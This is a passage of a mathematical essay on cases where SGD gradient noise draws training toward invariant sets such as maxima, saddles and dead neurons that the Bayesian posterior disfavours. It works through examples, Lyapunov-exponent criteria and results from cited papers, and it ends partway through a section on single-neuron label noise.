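# Cases where SGD noise favors regions that Bayesian free energy disfavors

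## Free energy, gradient noise and invariant sets

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants train nearly all neural networks. SGD repeatedly moves the network's parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss, estimated from a small random batch of the training data. Bayesian inference instead assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters, and the resulting distribution, the posterior, puts most of its weight on settings that fit the data well. Some researchers, including Wang and Murfet (2026) in *Patterning*, use the posterior as a guide to what SGD will find. Wang and Murfet state that this correspondence is a hypothesis, not a theorem. The correspondence fails in some simple cases.

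One example, from *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023), has a single parameter θ and the loss L(θ) = ¼(θ² − μ)², where μ is a positive constant. The loss is zero at its two minima, θ = √μ and θ = −√μ, and μ²/4 at the local maximum between them, θ = 0. Suppose that L is the average loss per sample over n samples and that the prior on θ is flat. Then the posterior density at the maximum is e^(−nμ²/4) times the density at either minimum. For μ = 1 and 100 samples, that factor is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Now suppose θ moves down the gradient with random noise of size ζ|θ|, which shrinks to zero as θ approaches 0. Once ζ² reaches 2μ, θ settles at the local maximum.

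This noise in SGD comes from the data and the architecture rather than being added by hand, so we have to work out its form before we can say whether real training resembles the picture.

### The noise in SGD

From here on θ stands for the whole vector of parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training sample i, and L(θ) for the average of ℓᵢ(θ) over all n samples. One step of SGD picks a random batch of B samples and replaces θ by

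θ − η × (the average of ∇ℓᵢ(θ) over the batch),

where η is the learning rate. The gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient ∇L(θ). It averages to zero over the possible batches, so what characterizes it is its covariance. For one sample picked at random, the covariance matrix Σ(θ) is the average over i of

(∇ℓᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)) (∇ℓᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ))ᵀ,

and a batch of B independent picks divides it by B.

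Σ depends on θ, and two one-parameter examples show how this can affect whether SGD comes to rest. *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2015) considers two samples with losses (θ − 1)² − 1 and (θ + 1)² − 1. Their average is θ², which has its minimum at zero. Each sample's gradient differs from the average gradient by ±2 at every θ, so the noise has the same variance everywhere, and SGD with batches of one keeps fluctuating around the minimum with a variance of roughly η. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the loss xθ²/2, where x is a random number that changes from sample to sample. The gradient is xθ, and its variance is θ² times the variance of x. At θ = 0 every sample has zero gradient, so SGD stays there even if zero is a maximum of the average loss.

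Much of the theory replaces the discrete steps by a stochastic differential equation, which is an equation for continuous motion with a steady drift and a random part:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √T Σ(θ)^½ dW, with T = η/B.

Here W is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous random motion, and one SGD step corresponds to time η. The noise in one step has covariance η²Σ/B, and the random part of the equation builds up covariance ηTΣ over time η. Matching the two gives T = η/B. This ratio is the noise level, so in this model doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged.

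Li and colleagues proved that the equation is a first-order weak approximation of SGD. "Weak" means that it matches distributions rather than individual paths. For any reasonable function of the parameters, the expected values under SGD and under the equation differ by at most a constant times η. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, a 2025 thesis, proves results of the same order for SGD that samples with replacement. Li and colleagues' theorem covers a fixed span of training time, with η small. Claims about where SGD ends up concern unlimited time, and often a large η, so they need either a separate argument or a direct analysis of the discrete steps.

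### Free energy and the learning coefficient

To compare SGD with the posterior, let ℓᵢ be the negative log-likelihood of sample i, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. The usual squared-error and cross-entropy losses have this form, up to constants. The posterior density at θ is then proportional to φ(θ)e^(−nL(θ)), where φ is the prior, the distribution that encodes which parameters are plausible before any data arrive. The weight of a region U is the integral of this expression over U, and the free energy F(U) is minus the logarithm of that weight. Lower free energy therefore means higher weight, and a region whose free energy is lower by 10 has about 22,000 times the posterior weight.

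Sumio Watanabe worked out how free energy behaves as the number of samples grows. His singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, neural networks among them, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted his result to a small region around one local minimum θ₀ of the loss:

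F ≈ nL(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The terms omitted from the formula stay bounded in probability as n grows. The expansion requires some technical conditions, including that θ₀ be at least as degenerate as any equally good nearby point.

The term nL(θ₀), the total loss over the data set at the bottom of the region, measures fit. The term λ log n penalizes regions where the parameters must be set precisely to keep the loss low. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains this penalty for an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions. With n samples, the posterior shrinks to a ball with radius about n^(−1/2) and volume about n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n, so λ = d/2 and the formula reduces to the classical Bayesian information criterion, which adds ½ log n for each parameter. For neural networks, λ is usually smaller than d/2 because some directions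 in parameter space do not change what the network computes. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show that if the loss near a minimum depends on only d′ of the d directions, and is quadratic in those, then λ = d′/2. The last term is a small correction involving the multiplicity m, a whole number of at least one. It matters when two regions have the same loss and the same λ.

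With n = 10,000, log n is about 9.2 and log log n about 2.2. A gap of 0.01 in the average loss per sample changes the free energy by 100, so the region with the higher loss would need a λ lower by nearly 11 to compensate. Since n grows much faster than log n, the same loss gap requires a larger difference in λ as the amount of data increases. The preference for low λ therefore determines which region has the lower free energy only when their losses are equal or very nearly so, which is the setting where Wang and Murfet rely on it.

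The exact definition of λ and m uses volume. Take a small ball around θ₀ in which no point has a lower loss than θ₀ itself, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in it whose loss exceeds L(θ₀) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For the one-parameter loss w², the condition w² < ε picks out an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the two intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2: the flatter loss leaves ten times as much room for parameters that are nearly perfect, and the advantage grows as ε shrinks. The link to free energy is visible here too. The integral of e^(−nw²) is √(π/n), and minus its logarithm contains ½ log n, while the integral of e^(−nw⁴) is proportional to n^(−1/4) and gives ¼ log n.

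Both of these have m = 1. Levine's example of a higher multiplicity is the two-parameter loss a²b², which is zero along both coordinate axes. Near the crossing, the area of the nearly perfect region is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ is still 1/2 but m is 2. The extra logarithm makes the region slightly larger, so at equal λ, the point with the larger m has the lower free energy.

The definition requires a local minimum. At the top of the hump in the double valley, every nearby point has a lower loss than θ = 0, so a whole small interval counts as within tolerance however small ε is. The volume therefore never shrinks, and there is no exponent to measure. The same thing happens at a saddle in the directions where the loss falls. Levine lists what to use instead at saddles as an open problem and offers one candidate, which counts the points whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or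 below. This two-sided exponent is 1/2 at the hump, and λ is also 1/2 at each valley, so the three points are equally degenerate by this measure and only the loss distinguishes them.

Free energy does not have this restriction, because the integral over a region exists whatever the region contains. For a small interval around the hump, the leading term of the free energy is n times the lowest loss in the interval. That loss occurs at the interval's edges and is close to μ²/4. So a maximum or a saddle can lie in a region of high free energy even though it has no λ.

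The tempered posterior multiplies the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature β, which makes the density proportional to φ(θ)e^(−βnL(θ)). At β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, at β = 0 it is the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on the best-fitting parameters. A high temperature 1/β therefore gives the data less weight. This temperature describes a distribution, whereas the noise level T describes a training run, and whether one determines the other is in dispute. To leading order, tempering replaces n by βn in the free energy, which can greatly change how much lower λ must be to offset a given loss gap. With n = 10,000 again and β = 0.01, the loss gap of 0.01 adds 1 to the free energy instead of 100, and a λ lower by about 0.22 is enough to offset it.

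Tempering also gives a practical way to estimate λ. Samples from a tempered posterior confined to the neighborhood of θ₀ have a total loss nL that exceeds its value at θ₀ by about λ/β on average, so multiplying the average excess by β gives an estimate of λ. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, use β ≈ 1/log n and recover the known theoretical values in deep linear networks (networks without a nonlinear activation) of up to 100 million parameters.

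### Sets that SGD cannot leave

In the example of Ziyin and colleagues, SGD cannot leave the point θ = 0 because every sample's gradient vanishes there. Chen and colleagues generalize this to invariant sets, which are sets of parameters that SGD never leaves once it is inside, whatever the batches, batch size or learning rate. The whole parameter space is trivially an invariant set. So is any single point that fits every sample perfectly, because every sample's gradient is zero there. Almost every network also has two other kinds of invariant set, neither of which is related to fitting the data.

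For the first kind, consider a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a. On input x it passes a·σ(w·x + b) to the next layer, where σ is the activation function. Suppose that σ(0) = 0, which holds for tanh, ReLU, GELU and most other activations in current use, though not for the logistic sigmoid. Now suppose w, b and a are all zero. The derivative of any sample's loss with respect to a contains the factor σ(w·x + b), which is σ(0) = 0. The derivatives with respect to w and b contain the factor a, which is also zero. So no batch produces a gradient on this neuron. The neuron stays dead, and the network behaves as if it had been removed. This requires both a and the incoming parameters to be zero. If only a is zero, the incoming weights still produce a signal, so a receives a gradient and the neuron can become active again.

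The second kind needs no condition on the activation. Suppose two neurons in the same layer have equal incoming weights, equal biases and equal outgoing weights. Every sample then gives both neurons the same gradient, so they stay equal throughout training. Together they are equivalent to a single neuron with twice the outgoing weight.

A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each has 200 invariant sets of the first kind, one per neuron, and 9,900 of the second, one per pair of neurons in the same layer. Chen and colleagues note that the conditions are stricter for neurons with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

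Both kinds come from symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, if the activation is odd, as tanh is. Each operation is a reflection of parameter space, and the points it leaves in place form a mirror, which is the set where the two neurons are equal or the set where the neuron's weights are all zero. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves that at any point on such a mirror, each sample's gradient has no component perpendicular to the mirror, for any loss function and any data. This is because the symmetry gives the same loss at displacements s and −s from the mirror in any perpendicular direction, and a smooth function with that property has slope zero at s = 0.

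ReLU and GELU are not odd, so the sign reversal is not an exact symmetry for them. Chen and colleagues show that an approximate symmetry is enough. Near the set, the neuron's contribution is the product of its outgoing weight and its activation, which are both small. Reversing the signs therefore changes the loss only to second order in the distance from the set, and the perpendicular slope on the set is still zero.

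The symmetry has to hold for every sample separately, as Ramachandran and Sra (2026) state explicitly in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*. In the two-sample example of Li and colleagues, the average loss θ² is symmetric about zero, but the individual losses (θ − 1)² − 1 and (θ + 1)² − 1 are not, so SGD with a batch size of one moves θ off zero.

Because the symmetry holds for every sample, no sample's gradient on the set has a component perpendicular to it. The average gradient therefore has none, and neither does any sample's deviation from the average, so the perpendicular part of Σ is exactly zero on the set. Noise along the set can persist, so the rest of the network continues to train as usual.

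None of this depends on the loss being low on the set. For example, suppose a network with one neuron, f = a·tanh(wx), is trained with squared-error loss ½(f − y)² on two samples that share the input x = 1 but have labels 2 and 0. The best prediction is 1, which infinitely many pairs of a and w produce, and the average loss there is ½. At a = w = 0 the prediction is 0 and the average loss is 1. This point is a saddle, and the loss falls if a and w move away from zero together with the same sign. Each label differs from the mean label by 1, so each sample's gradient noise is, up to sign, the gradient of f, which is zero only at a = w = 0. The noise therefore vanishes at a saddle with twice the minimum loss but persists at every minimum. Ziyin remarks that symmetric points are in general saddles, so the saddle is not peculiar to this example.

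Invariance alone does not trap SGD, because a random initialization lands exactly on one of these sets with probability zero. Trapping depends on whether SGD that starts *near* such a set moves toward it or away from it, so we need to know what determines the direction.

### Three views

Chen and colleagues, as well as Ziyin, hold that gradient noise itself draws SGD toward invariant sets because the noise vanishes there, and that this can happen even where the average gradient points away. A second view treats SGD as an approximate sampler from a tempered posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes the temperature to be proportional to η/(nB), assuming that the gradient covariance varies slowly with θ. On this view SGD should favor low λ, much as Larsson (2026) finds for constant, isotropic noise in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set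 of real-analytic potentials*. A third view is that the troublesome cases are artefacts of toy losses and of a learning rate that never decreases, since SGD is known to escape saddles when the learning rate decreases to zero during training, as Ziyin and colleagues themselves point out.

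## The view that noise draws SGD to invariant sets: settling at a local maximum

Simple arithmetic on a one-parameter example can show whether gradient noise can hold SGD at a point that the average gradient pushes it away from. In their 2021 paper on local maxima, Ziyin and colleagues use the per-sample loss xθ²/2 from the previous section and let x be either 1 or a − 1 with equal probability. The mean of x is a/2, so the average loss is aθ²/4, which has its maximum at θ = 0 when a is negative.

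### A product of random factors

The gradient on one sample is xθ, so a step of SGD with a batch size of one multiplies θ by 1 − ηx. With a = −1 and η = 0.8, a sample with x = 1 multiplies θ by 0.2, and a sample with x = −2 multiplies it by 2.6. The average factor is 1.4, so the mean of θ over many runs grows by 40% per step, just as θ does under gradient descent on the average loss.

In a typical long run, however, about half the steps multiply θ by 0.2 and the other half multiply it by 2.6. One step of each kind multiplies θ by 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52, so its distance from zero roughly halves every two steps on average.

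Logarithms make this precise. After t steps, log|θ| has changed by the sum of t independent copies of log|1 − ηx|. By the law of large numbers, this sum divided by t approaches

Λ = E[log|1 − ηx|],

where E denotes the average over samples. Λ is the Lyapunov exponent of the point θ = 0, the average growth rate per step of the logarithm of the distance to it. If Λ is negative, θ converges to zero from any starting point. In the example, Λ = ½ log 0.52 ≈ −0.33. Ziyin and colleagues proved that SGD converges to the maximum when Λ < 0, and Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that it does so only then, whatever the distribution of x.

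The mean of θ quickly becomes much larger than its value in a typical run. After 100 steps, the mean is about 4 × 10¹⁴ times the starting value, while the median is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ times the starting value. A run needs at least 63 large factors in 100 steps to end up farther from zero than it began, which happens with a probability of about 0.6%. The mean comes almost entirely from runs with around 93 large factors, which have a probability on the order of 10⁻²⁰, so no practical simulation would contain one.

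The contrast is even greater at η = 1. A sample with x = 1 sends θ to exactly zero, where it stays, and a sample with x = −2 triples it. After t steps, the probability that θ is not zero is only 2⁻ᵗ, yet the mean of θ grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and the mean of θ² by a factor of 4.5. Anyone who relied on either average would conclude that SGD escapes exponentially fast.

When a = −1, SGD is trapped at the maximum if Λ is negative, which requires (1 − η)(1 + 2η) to lie between −1 and 1. This holds for η between 0.5 and (1 + √17)/4 ≈ 1.28. At η = 1, Λ is minus infinity. Below 0.5, the noise is too weak to trap θ, and it moves away from the maximum. This escape is fastest at η = 0.25, where the typical distance grows by only 6% per step. Ziyin and colleagues show that the fastest escape rate for η up to 1 goes to zero as a does. For a = −0.1, it is about 0.1% per step. Above 1.28, the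 steps overshoot so far that θ diverges, and in the corresponding range for positive a, SGD leaves even a minimum.

The batch size matters as well. With two samples per batch and η = 0.8, the factors are 0.2, 1.4 and 2.6, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. That gives Λ ≈ +0.005, so averaging over two samples is enough to let SGD escape, though very slowly.

Ziyin and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs with a = −1 and η = 0.8, and the distribution of θ concentrated at the maximum, as predicted. They also measured how often runs escaped across a grid of a and η values, and the boundary between escape and trapping matched the formula.

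### Adding minima

The quadratic example has no minimum around which a posterior could concentrate. Ziyin and colleagues therefore ran a second version with θ⁴/4 added to each sample's loss. For a = −1, the average loss is −θ²/4 + θ⁴/4, which has minima at θ ≈ ±0.71, where the loss is 0.0625 lower than at the maximum. With η = 0.8, the distribution again concentrated at the maximum. No run converged to either minimum, although many had started close to one.

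To compare free energies, we treat the average loss as a negative log-likelihood per sample. With n = 1,000, the fit term is 62.5 lower at a minimum than at the maximum. Each minimum is locally quadratic in one dimension, so λ = ½ and the complexity penalty is ½ log 1,000 ≈ 3.5. Even if a small interval around the maximum incurs no penalty, the free energy of a minimum is about 59 lower, so the posterior gives the minimum about 4 × 10²⁵ times as much weight.

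The gradient noise at the minima explains why no run settled there. At θ = 0.71 the average gradient is zero, but the gradient on a single sample is 1.06 or −1.06, so one step takes θ to −0.14 or to 1.56. The value −0.14 is easily close enough to the maximum for SGD to reach it. From 1.56, a sample with x = 1 sends θ to −2.70, and from there every possible step increases |θ|. At least a quarter of the runs that start exactly at a minimum therefore diverge. So at this learning rate the quartic example shows both attraction to the maximum and instability, and the instability is not evidence that noise draws SGD to invariant sets.

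In a milder setting, a = −0.1, η = 0.2, and runs start anywhere between −1 and 1. The quadratic part of the loss gives the factors 0.8 and 1.22, whose product is 0.976, so Λ ≈ −0.012. The quartic term subtracts 0.2θ² from each factor. Because |θ| never exceeds about 1.05, the factors stay positive and no run can diverge. Each factor is also no larger than in the quadratic example, so θ shrinks at least as fast as it does there. Every run therefore converges to the maximum with probability one, including runs that start at a minimum.

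The minima are only 0.000625 below the maximum, so with 1,000 samples the posterior favors neither strongly. With 100,000 samples, the free energy of the minima is about 57 lower than that of the maximum. SGD behaves the same at both sample sizes because its update does not depend on n once the distribution of x is fixed. Increasing n can therefore make the posterior favor the minima as strongly as one likes without changing where SGD ends up.

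### The double well

The discrete examples establish where θ converges when noise dominates, but they give no simple formula for its distribution at intermediate noise levels. The double well of Chen and colleagues, with which this account began, does. Its minima are at ±√μ, and its equation of motion is

dθ = −(θ³ − μθ) dt + ζθ dB,

where B is here Brownian motion and not the batch size.

Suppose θ starts out positive. It then stays positive, so its logarithm z = log θ is well defined. The ordinary chain rule would give z a drift of μ − θ², but random motion adds a correction. Multiplying θ by 1 + ε or 1 − ε with equal probability leaves its mean unchanged, yet on average changes its logarithm by ½ log(1 − ε²), which is about −ε²/2. Noise proportional to θ therefore lowers log θ on average, and in continuous time the equation for z becomes

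dz = (μ − ζ²/2 − θ²) dt + ζ dB.

Close to zero, θ² is negligible and the process is geometric Brownian motion, the standard model for quantities that grow or shrink by random percentages. Its mean grows at rate μ, while its logarithm drifts at rate μ − ζ²/2. When ζ² exceeds 2μ, the logarithm drifts downward without limit, so θ tends to zero, as in the discrete example with Λ < 0.

The noise in z has constant size, which makes the long-run distribution easy to find. For an equation with drift f(z) and constant noise ζ, the stationary density is proportional to the exponential of (2/ζ²) times the integral of f. Converting back from z to θ means dividing by θ, and the result is

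p(θ) ∝ θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) e^(−θ²/ζ²).

Chen and colleagues write this density in terms of a modified potential. The printed coefficient of log θ in that potential is 2μ/ζ² − 2, but it should be μ − ζ². The error does not affect their collapse threshold, which is correct.

The density has its peak at θ² = μ − ζ². So for weak noise θ is most often found near the minimum, and as the noise increases the peak moves inward and reaches zero at ζ² = μ. Beyond that the density is infinite at zero, but the total weight is finite as long as the exponent of θ is above −1, so θ still spends time at every distance from the maximum. At ζ² = 2μ the exponent reaches −1. The weight near zero is then infinite compared with the weight anywhere else, and the whole distribution collapses onto the maximum. For μ = 1 the formula gives these long-run values:

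| ζ² | Most likely θ | Mean of θ² | Probability that θ is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 47% |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 77% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The mean of θ² is μ − ζ²/2, which falls steadily to zero as the noise increases. The bias toward the maximum therefore grows gradually, and a run can spend most of its time near the maximum well before the noise is strong enough to make it converge there. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the fraction of trajectories very close to zero rose abruptly at the predicted collapse threshold.

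In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Ziyin and colleagues analyze an equivalent continuous-time equation and place the transition where the density first becomes infinite at zero, which is ζ² = μ in the notation of the double well. At that point the total weight is still finite and θ has not collapsed. Their exact discrete formula supports a higher threshold. For small |a|, it puts the start of the trapped range at η ≈ |a|, which corresponds to ζ² = 2μ.

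Convergence to the maximum also requires the noise to vanish there. When Ziyin and colleagues added a second source of noise whose size does not depend on θ, the stationary density became finite everywhere. In the double well, if this constant noise has size s, the density levels off about s/ζ from zero. Above the collapse threshold, a small s still leaves most of the weight close to the maximum, but θ keeps moving and sometimes reaches the minima. The most likely value of θ is the same with or without the added noise.

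### Saddles with and without noise

Near zero, the double well depends on only two numbers, the curvature of the loss and the rate at which the noise grows with distance. Chen and colleagues prove that the same holds for any smooth one-parameter loss with an invariant point at θ = 0. Let D(θ) = TΣ(θ)/2, which is half the variance that the noise builds up per unit of time. Invariance makes L′(0), D(0) and D′(0) all zero, so to leading order the process is geometric Brownian motion. The point is stochastically attractive if

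L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

and it is not if the sum is negative. (If the sum is exactly zero, higher derivatives decide.) In the double well L″(0) = −μ and D″(0) = ζ², which gives back ζ² > 2μ. Since D is proportional to T = η/B, the steepest maximum that can attract SGD has a curvature proportional to the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

This condition seems to conflict with well-known theorems that SGD escapes from saddles. Ziyin and colleagues explain that one such theorem, proved by Ge, Huang and colleagues in 2015, assumes that gradient fluctuations are bounded and that some noise remains at the saddle. Neither assumption holds in the quadratic example. The noise there shrinks to zero as θ approaches the maximum, and it grows without limit as θ increases, so a single step can bring θ back from far away.

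The 2024 paper by Ziyin and colleagues classifies saddles by this difference. At a Type-I saddle, gradient noise is present and pushes SGD off it. At a Type-II saddle, every sample's gradient is zero in all directions where the average loss curves downward or is flat. A single ReLU neuron can have both types. The saddle is Type-II where all the neuron's weights are zero, and generally Type-I where only its outgoing weight is zero. In a simulated ReLU network, SGD left the Type-I saddle immediately in every run but escaped the Type-II saddle only after a long delay.

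Both papers count maxima as saddles, so a local maximum on an invariant set is an extreme case of a Type-II saddle, one with no upward directions. The one-parameter examples are therefore less unusual than they look. They share vanishing noise with the saddles of real networks, and the dynamics near a Type-II saddle have the same multiplicative form in any number of dimensions.

### Products of random matrices

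With many parameters, let Δ be the displacement from a Type-II saddle at which the whole gradient vanishes for every sample. To leading order, one step of SGD replaces Δ by

(I − ηH)Δ,

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the current batch. The factor 1 − ηx has become a random matrix, and t steps multiply Δ by a product of t such matrices. The logarithm of a product of matrices is not the sum of their logarithms, because matrices do not commute, so the law of large numbers no longer applies directly.

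The Furstenberg–Kesten theorem (1960) states that the logarithm of the size of the matrix product, divided by t, approaches a fixed number Λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, with probability one. Ziyin and colleagues use this theorem to prove that, apart from the borderline case Λ = 0, the linearized dynamics converge to the saddle from every starting point if and only if Λ is negative. They call this convergence probabilistic stability, meaning that the probability of being more than any given distance from the saddle goes to zero.

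They also prove that no analysis based on averages could have found this convergence. The mean of Δ follows gradient descent on the average loss, and from almost every starting point, gradient descent moves away from a saddle that has a downward direction. The mean distance from the saddle is at least the length of the mean displacement, so it cannot go to zero either, and the same argument applies to the mean square. Every such saddle is therefore unstable by the usual criteria, even when almost every individual run converges to it.

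Fractional powers of the distance avoid this problem. In the example with factors 0.2 and 2.6, the mean distance grows by 40% per step, but the mean of its fourth root shrinks by about 3%. A nonnegative quantity whose expected value never rises rarely becomes large. If the fourth root starts at one tenth of some threshold, it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching that threshold. The attractivity theorems use the same idea. Ramachandran and Sra, for instance, bound the probability of escaping to a distance R from a starting distance r by (r/R)^(2α), where α depends on the balance between noise and curvature. Near zero in the double well, α can be as large as ½ − μ/ζ². With ζ² = 4μ this is ¼, so a parameter that starts at distance R/100 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching R.

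In general Λ has no simple formula. It does when every batch's H acts along the same single direction, because the problem is then one-dimensional again and Λ = E[log|1 − ηh|], where h is the curvature in that direction on one sample (or on one batch, if B is larger than one). Expanding the logarithm for small η gives −ηE[h] − ½η²E[h²]. If the average curvature is negative, this expression is below zero when

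η > 2|E[h]| / E[h²].

The numerator is the curvature that drives SGD away, and the denominator measures how much the curvature varies from sample to sample. For a = −0.1 in the quadratic example, the formula gives a threshold of 0.0905, close to the exact value of 0.0909. For a = −1 it gives 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the learning rate is too large for the expansion to be accurate. A batch of size B divides the variance of h by B, so when the variance dominates E[h²], the condition becomes a lower limit on T = η/B and matches the one from the continuous-time equation.

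Invariance makes collapse possible, but whether it happens depends on the ratio of noise to curvature. In the example with a = −1, the point θ = 0 is invariant at every learning rate, but SGD moves away from it at η = 0.25 and converges to it at η = 0.8. So a parameter that has come close to zero at η = 0.8 starts to grow again once the learning rate falls below 0.5.

### Noise in several directions

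When more than one direction leads away from an invariant set, noise has two opposing effects. Noise along the line from the set to the current parameters lowers the average logarithm of the distance between them, as in the double well. Noise at right angles to that line raises this average, because any sideways step increases the distance.

The sufficient condition that Chen and colleagues prove for higher dimensions takes both effects into account. Let n be a unit vector perpendicular to the set, D the matrix version of the diffusion coefficient, and D⊥ its part perpendicular to the set. The set is attractive if there is some positive δ for which the second derivative along n of

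L − ½ Tr D⊥ + (1 − δ) nᵀDn

is positive at every point of the set and for every choice of n. The trace Tr D⊥ adds up the noise over all perpendicular directions, and nᵀDn is the noise along n alone. With a single perpendicular direction the two are equal, and as δ goes to zero the condition reduces to L″ + ½D″ > 0. The theorem also requires the noise along every n to grow at some minimum rate with distance from the set. If the condition holds in some directions and fails in others, the theorem does not settle whether the set is attractive.

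The number of directions can reverse the effect of the noise. Suppose the noise has the same variance in each of k perpendicular directions and grows in proportion to distance from the invariant set. Noise along the displacement lowers the logarithm of the distance, and noise in each of the k − 1 sideways directions raises it by the same amount. These effects cancel at k = 2, and for k = 3 or more the noise drives SGD away. Ramachandran and Sra draw the corresponding conclusion from their own form of the condition, finding that equal noise in all directions can trap SGD by itself only when there are fewer than two directions. With two or more, trapping SGD also requires a strong enough inward pull from the loss or from weight decay (a penalty that shrinks all weights toward zero).

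Gradient noise near a Type-II saddle comes from a random matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric, so the noise does not have this uniform shape. Ziyin and colleagues built a two-dimensional saddle with average curvatures of 0.1 and −0.1 and added a symmetric matrix of normally distributed noise. They estimated Λ from 800 runs at each learning rate. Λ was positive for small learning rates, negative over an intermediate range and positive again for very large ones, the same pattern as in the one-parameter example. Symmetry explains the trapping in two dimensions. The diagonal entries of their noise matrix have twice the variance of the off-diagonal ones, so the noise along the displacement has twice the variance of the noise across it. For this kind of noise, the two effects cancel at k = 3 instead of k = 2.

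That is still a small number. The weights of one neuron with 100 inputs span more than 100 directions perpendicular to the set where the neuron is dead. To trap such a neuron, the noise must have most of its variance in a few of these directions and be weak in most of the others. Data can produce such noise, for example when the inputs vary mainly along a few axes, but whether this happens depends on the network and data set.

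### How far the proofs reach

The argument is complete for a single parameter in discrete time. The criterion Λ < 0 is exact for the quadratic loss, and the example with a = −0.1 shows that SGD can still converge to the maximum when the loss also has minima. For many parameters, the results are partial. Ziyin and colleagues analyze the discrete steps of SGD, but only in linearized form. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that covers nonlinear losses, but it uses the continuous-time equation, and they list extending it to discrete steps as an open problem.

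The nearest result that covers discrete steps, nonlinear losses and many parameters concerns minima. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about minima at which the network fits every sample perfectly. Under some regularity conditions, such a minimum is locally stable if its Lyapunov exponent Λ is negative and not stable if Λ is positive. Stability here means that, from a set of starting points with positive volume, SGD has a positive probability of staying nearby and converging to a minimum as close to the given one as desired. Near such a minimum, a product of random matrices acts on the displacement, as it does near a Type-II saddle. The sign of Λ therefore probably matters in the same way at saddles, but the theorem does not cover them.

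All the results for many parameters are also local, in that they describe what happens once SGD is close to an invariant set. None gives the probability that a network with random initial weights gets that close. In the double well this question does not arise, because the noise at the minima never stops and eventually carries θ toward zero. But a large network may reach parameters that fit every sample perfectly, where the gradient noise also vanishes. If the Lyapunov exponent is negative there too, SGD can settle at either those parameters or the invariant set, and where a run ends depends on which it reaches first.

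## Neurons that die although the data support them

Ziyin and colleagues designed their one-parameter losses so that the gradient noise would vanish at zero. In a network, the noise on a dead neuron's weights vanishes without special design, so experiments on small networks can test whether SGD kills neurons that would lower the loss.

### One neuron with an ambiguous label

In the 2021 paper, Ziyin and colleagues trained the network f = w₂(w₁x)², which has one hidden neuron with a squaring activation. The only input is x = 1, and its label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. The output is v = w₂w₁², so the average squared error is v² − v + 2.5. The best output is the mean label, 0.5, with a loss of 2.25. A dead neuron outputs 0 and has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.25 above the minimum.

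The runs started with w₁ between −1 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 1, and lasted 10,000 steps. At η = 0.001 they ended in the valley of minima. At η = 0.1 all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle w₁ = w₂ = 0.

The size of the steps explains why no run stayed at a minimum. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, for example, the output is 0.5, but both labels are 1.5 away from it. One step therefore changes both weights by 0.3 at η = 0.1 and by 0.003 at η = 0.001.

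It is less clear what holds the runs at the saddle. When w₁ is close to zero, a step multiplies it by 1 + 8ηw₂ if the label is 2 and by 1 − 4ηw₂ if the label is −1. For positive w₂, the product of these factors is below 1 only if ηw₂ exceeds 1/8. At η = 0.1, noise therefore draws w₁ to zero only if w₂ is above 1.25, and every run started with w₂ below that. If w₂ is negative, however, the neuron can only output negative numbers or zero. Zero is then its best output, so the average gradient shrinks w₁. Many of the neurons may have died because noise pushed w₂ below zero and ordinary descent then shrank w₁. At the saddle itself, all second derivatives vanish, so the sign of the Lyapunov exponent does not determine whether noise holds SGD there. The experiment shows that noise can destroy a useful neuron, but it does not clearly show noise holding SGD at a saddle.

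### Signal against label noise

Chen and colleagues prove a threshold for a single neuron f = w₂σ(w₁x), where σ is smooth and σ(0) = 0. They use the whole data set at every step and add fresh random noise of variance ζ² to the labels. This label noise replaces batch sampling as the source of gradient noise and has a much simpler covariance. Its strength does not depend on the number of samples, as with SGD at a fixed batch size. The dead state w₁ = w₂ = 0 is stochastically attractive if

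|σ′(0)| ηζ²/2 > |Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ².

The right-hand side is the steepness of the best-fitting line through the origin, which measures how strongly the data favor a working neuron. The left-hand side grows with the learning rate and the label noise.

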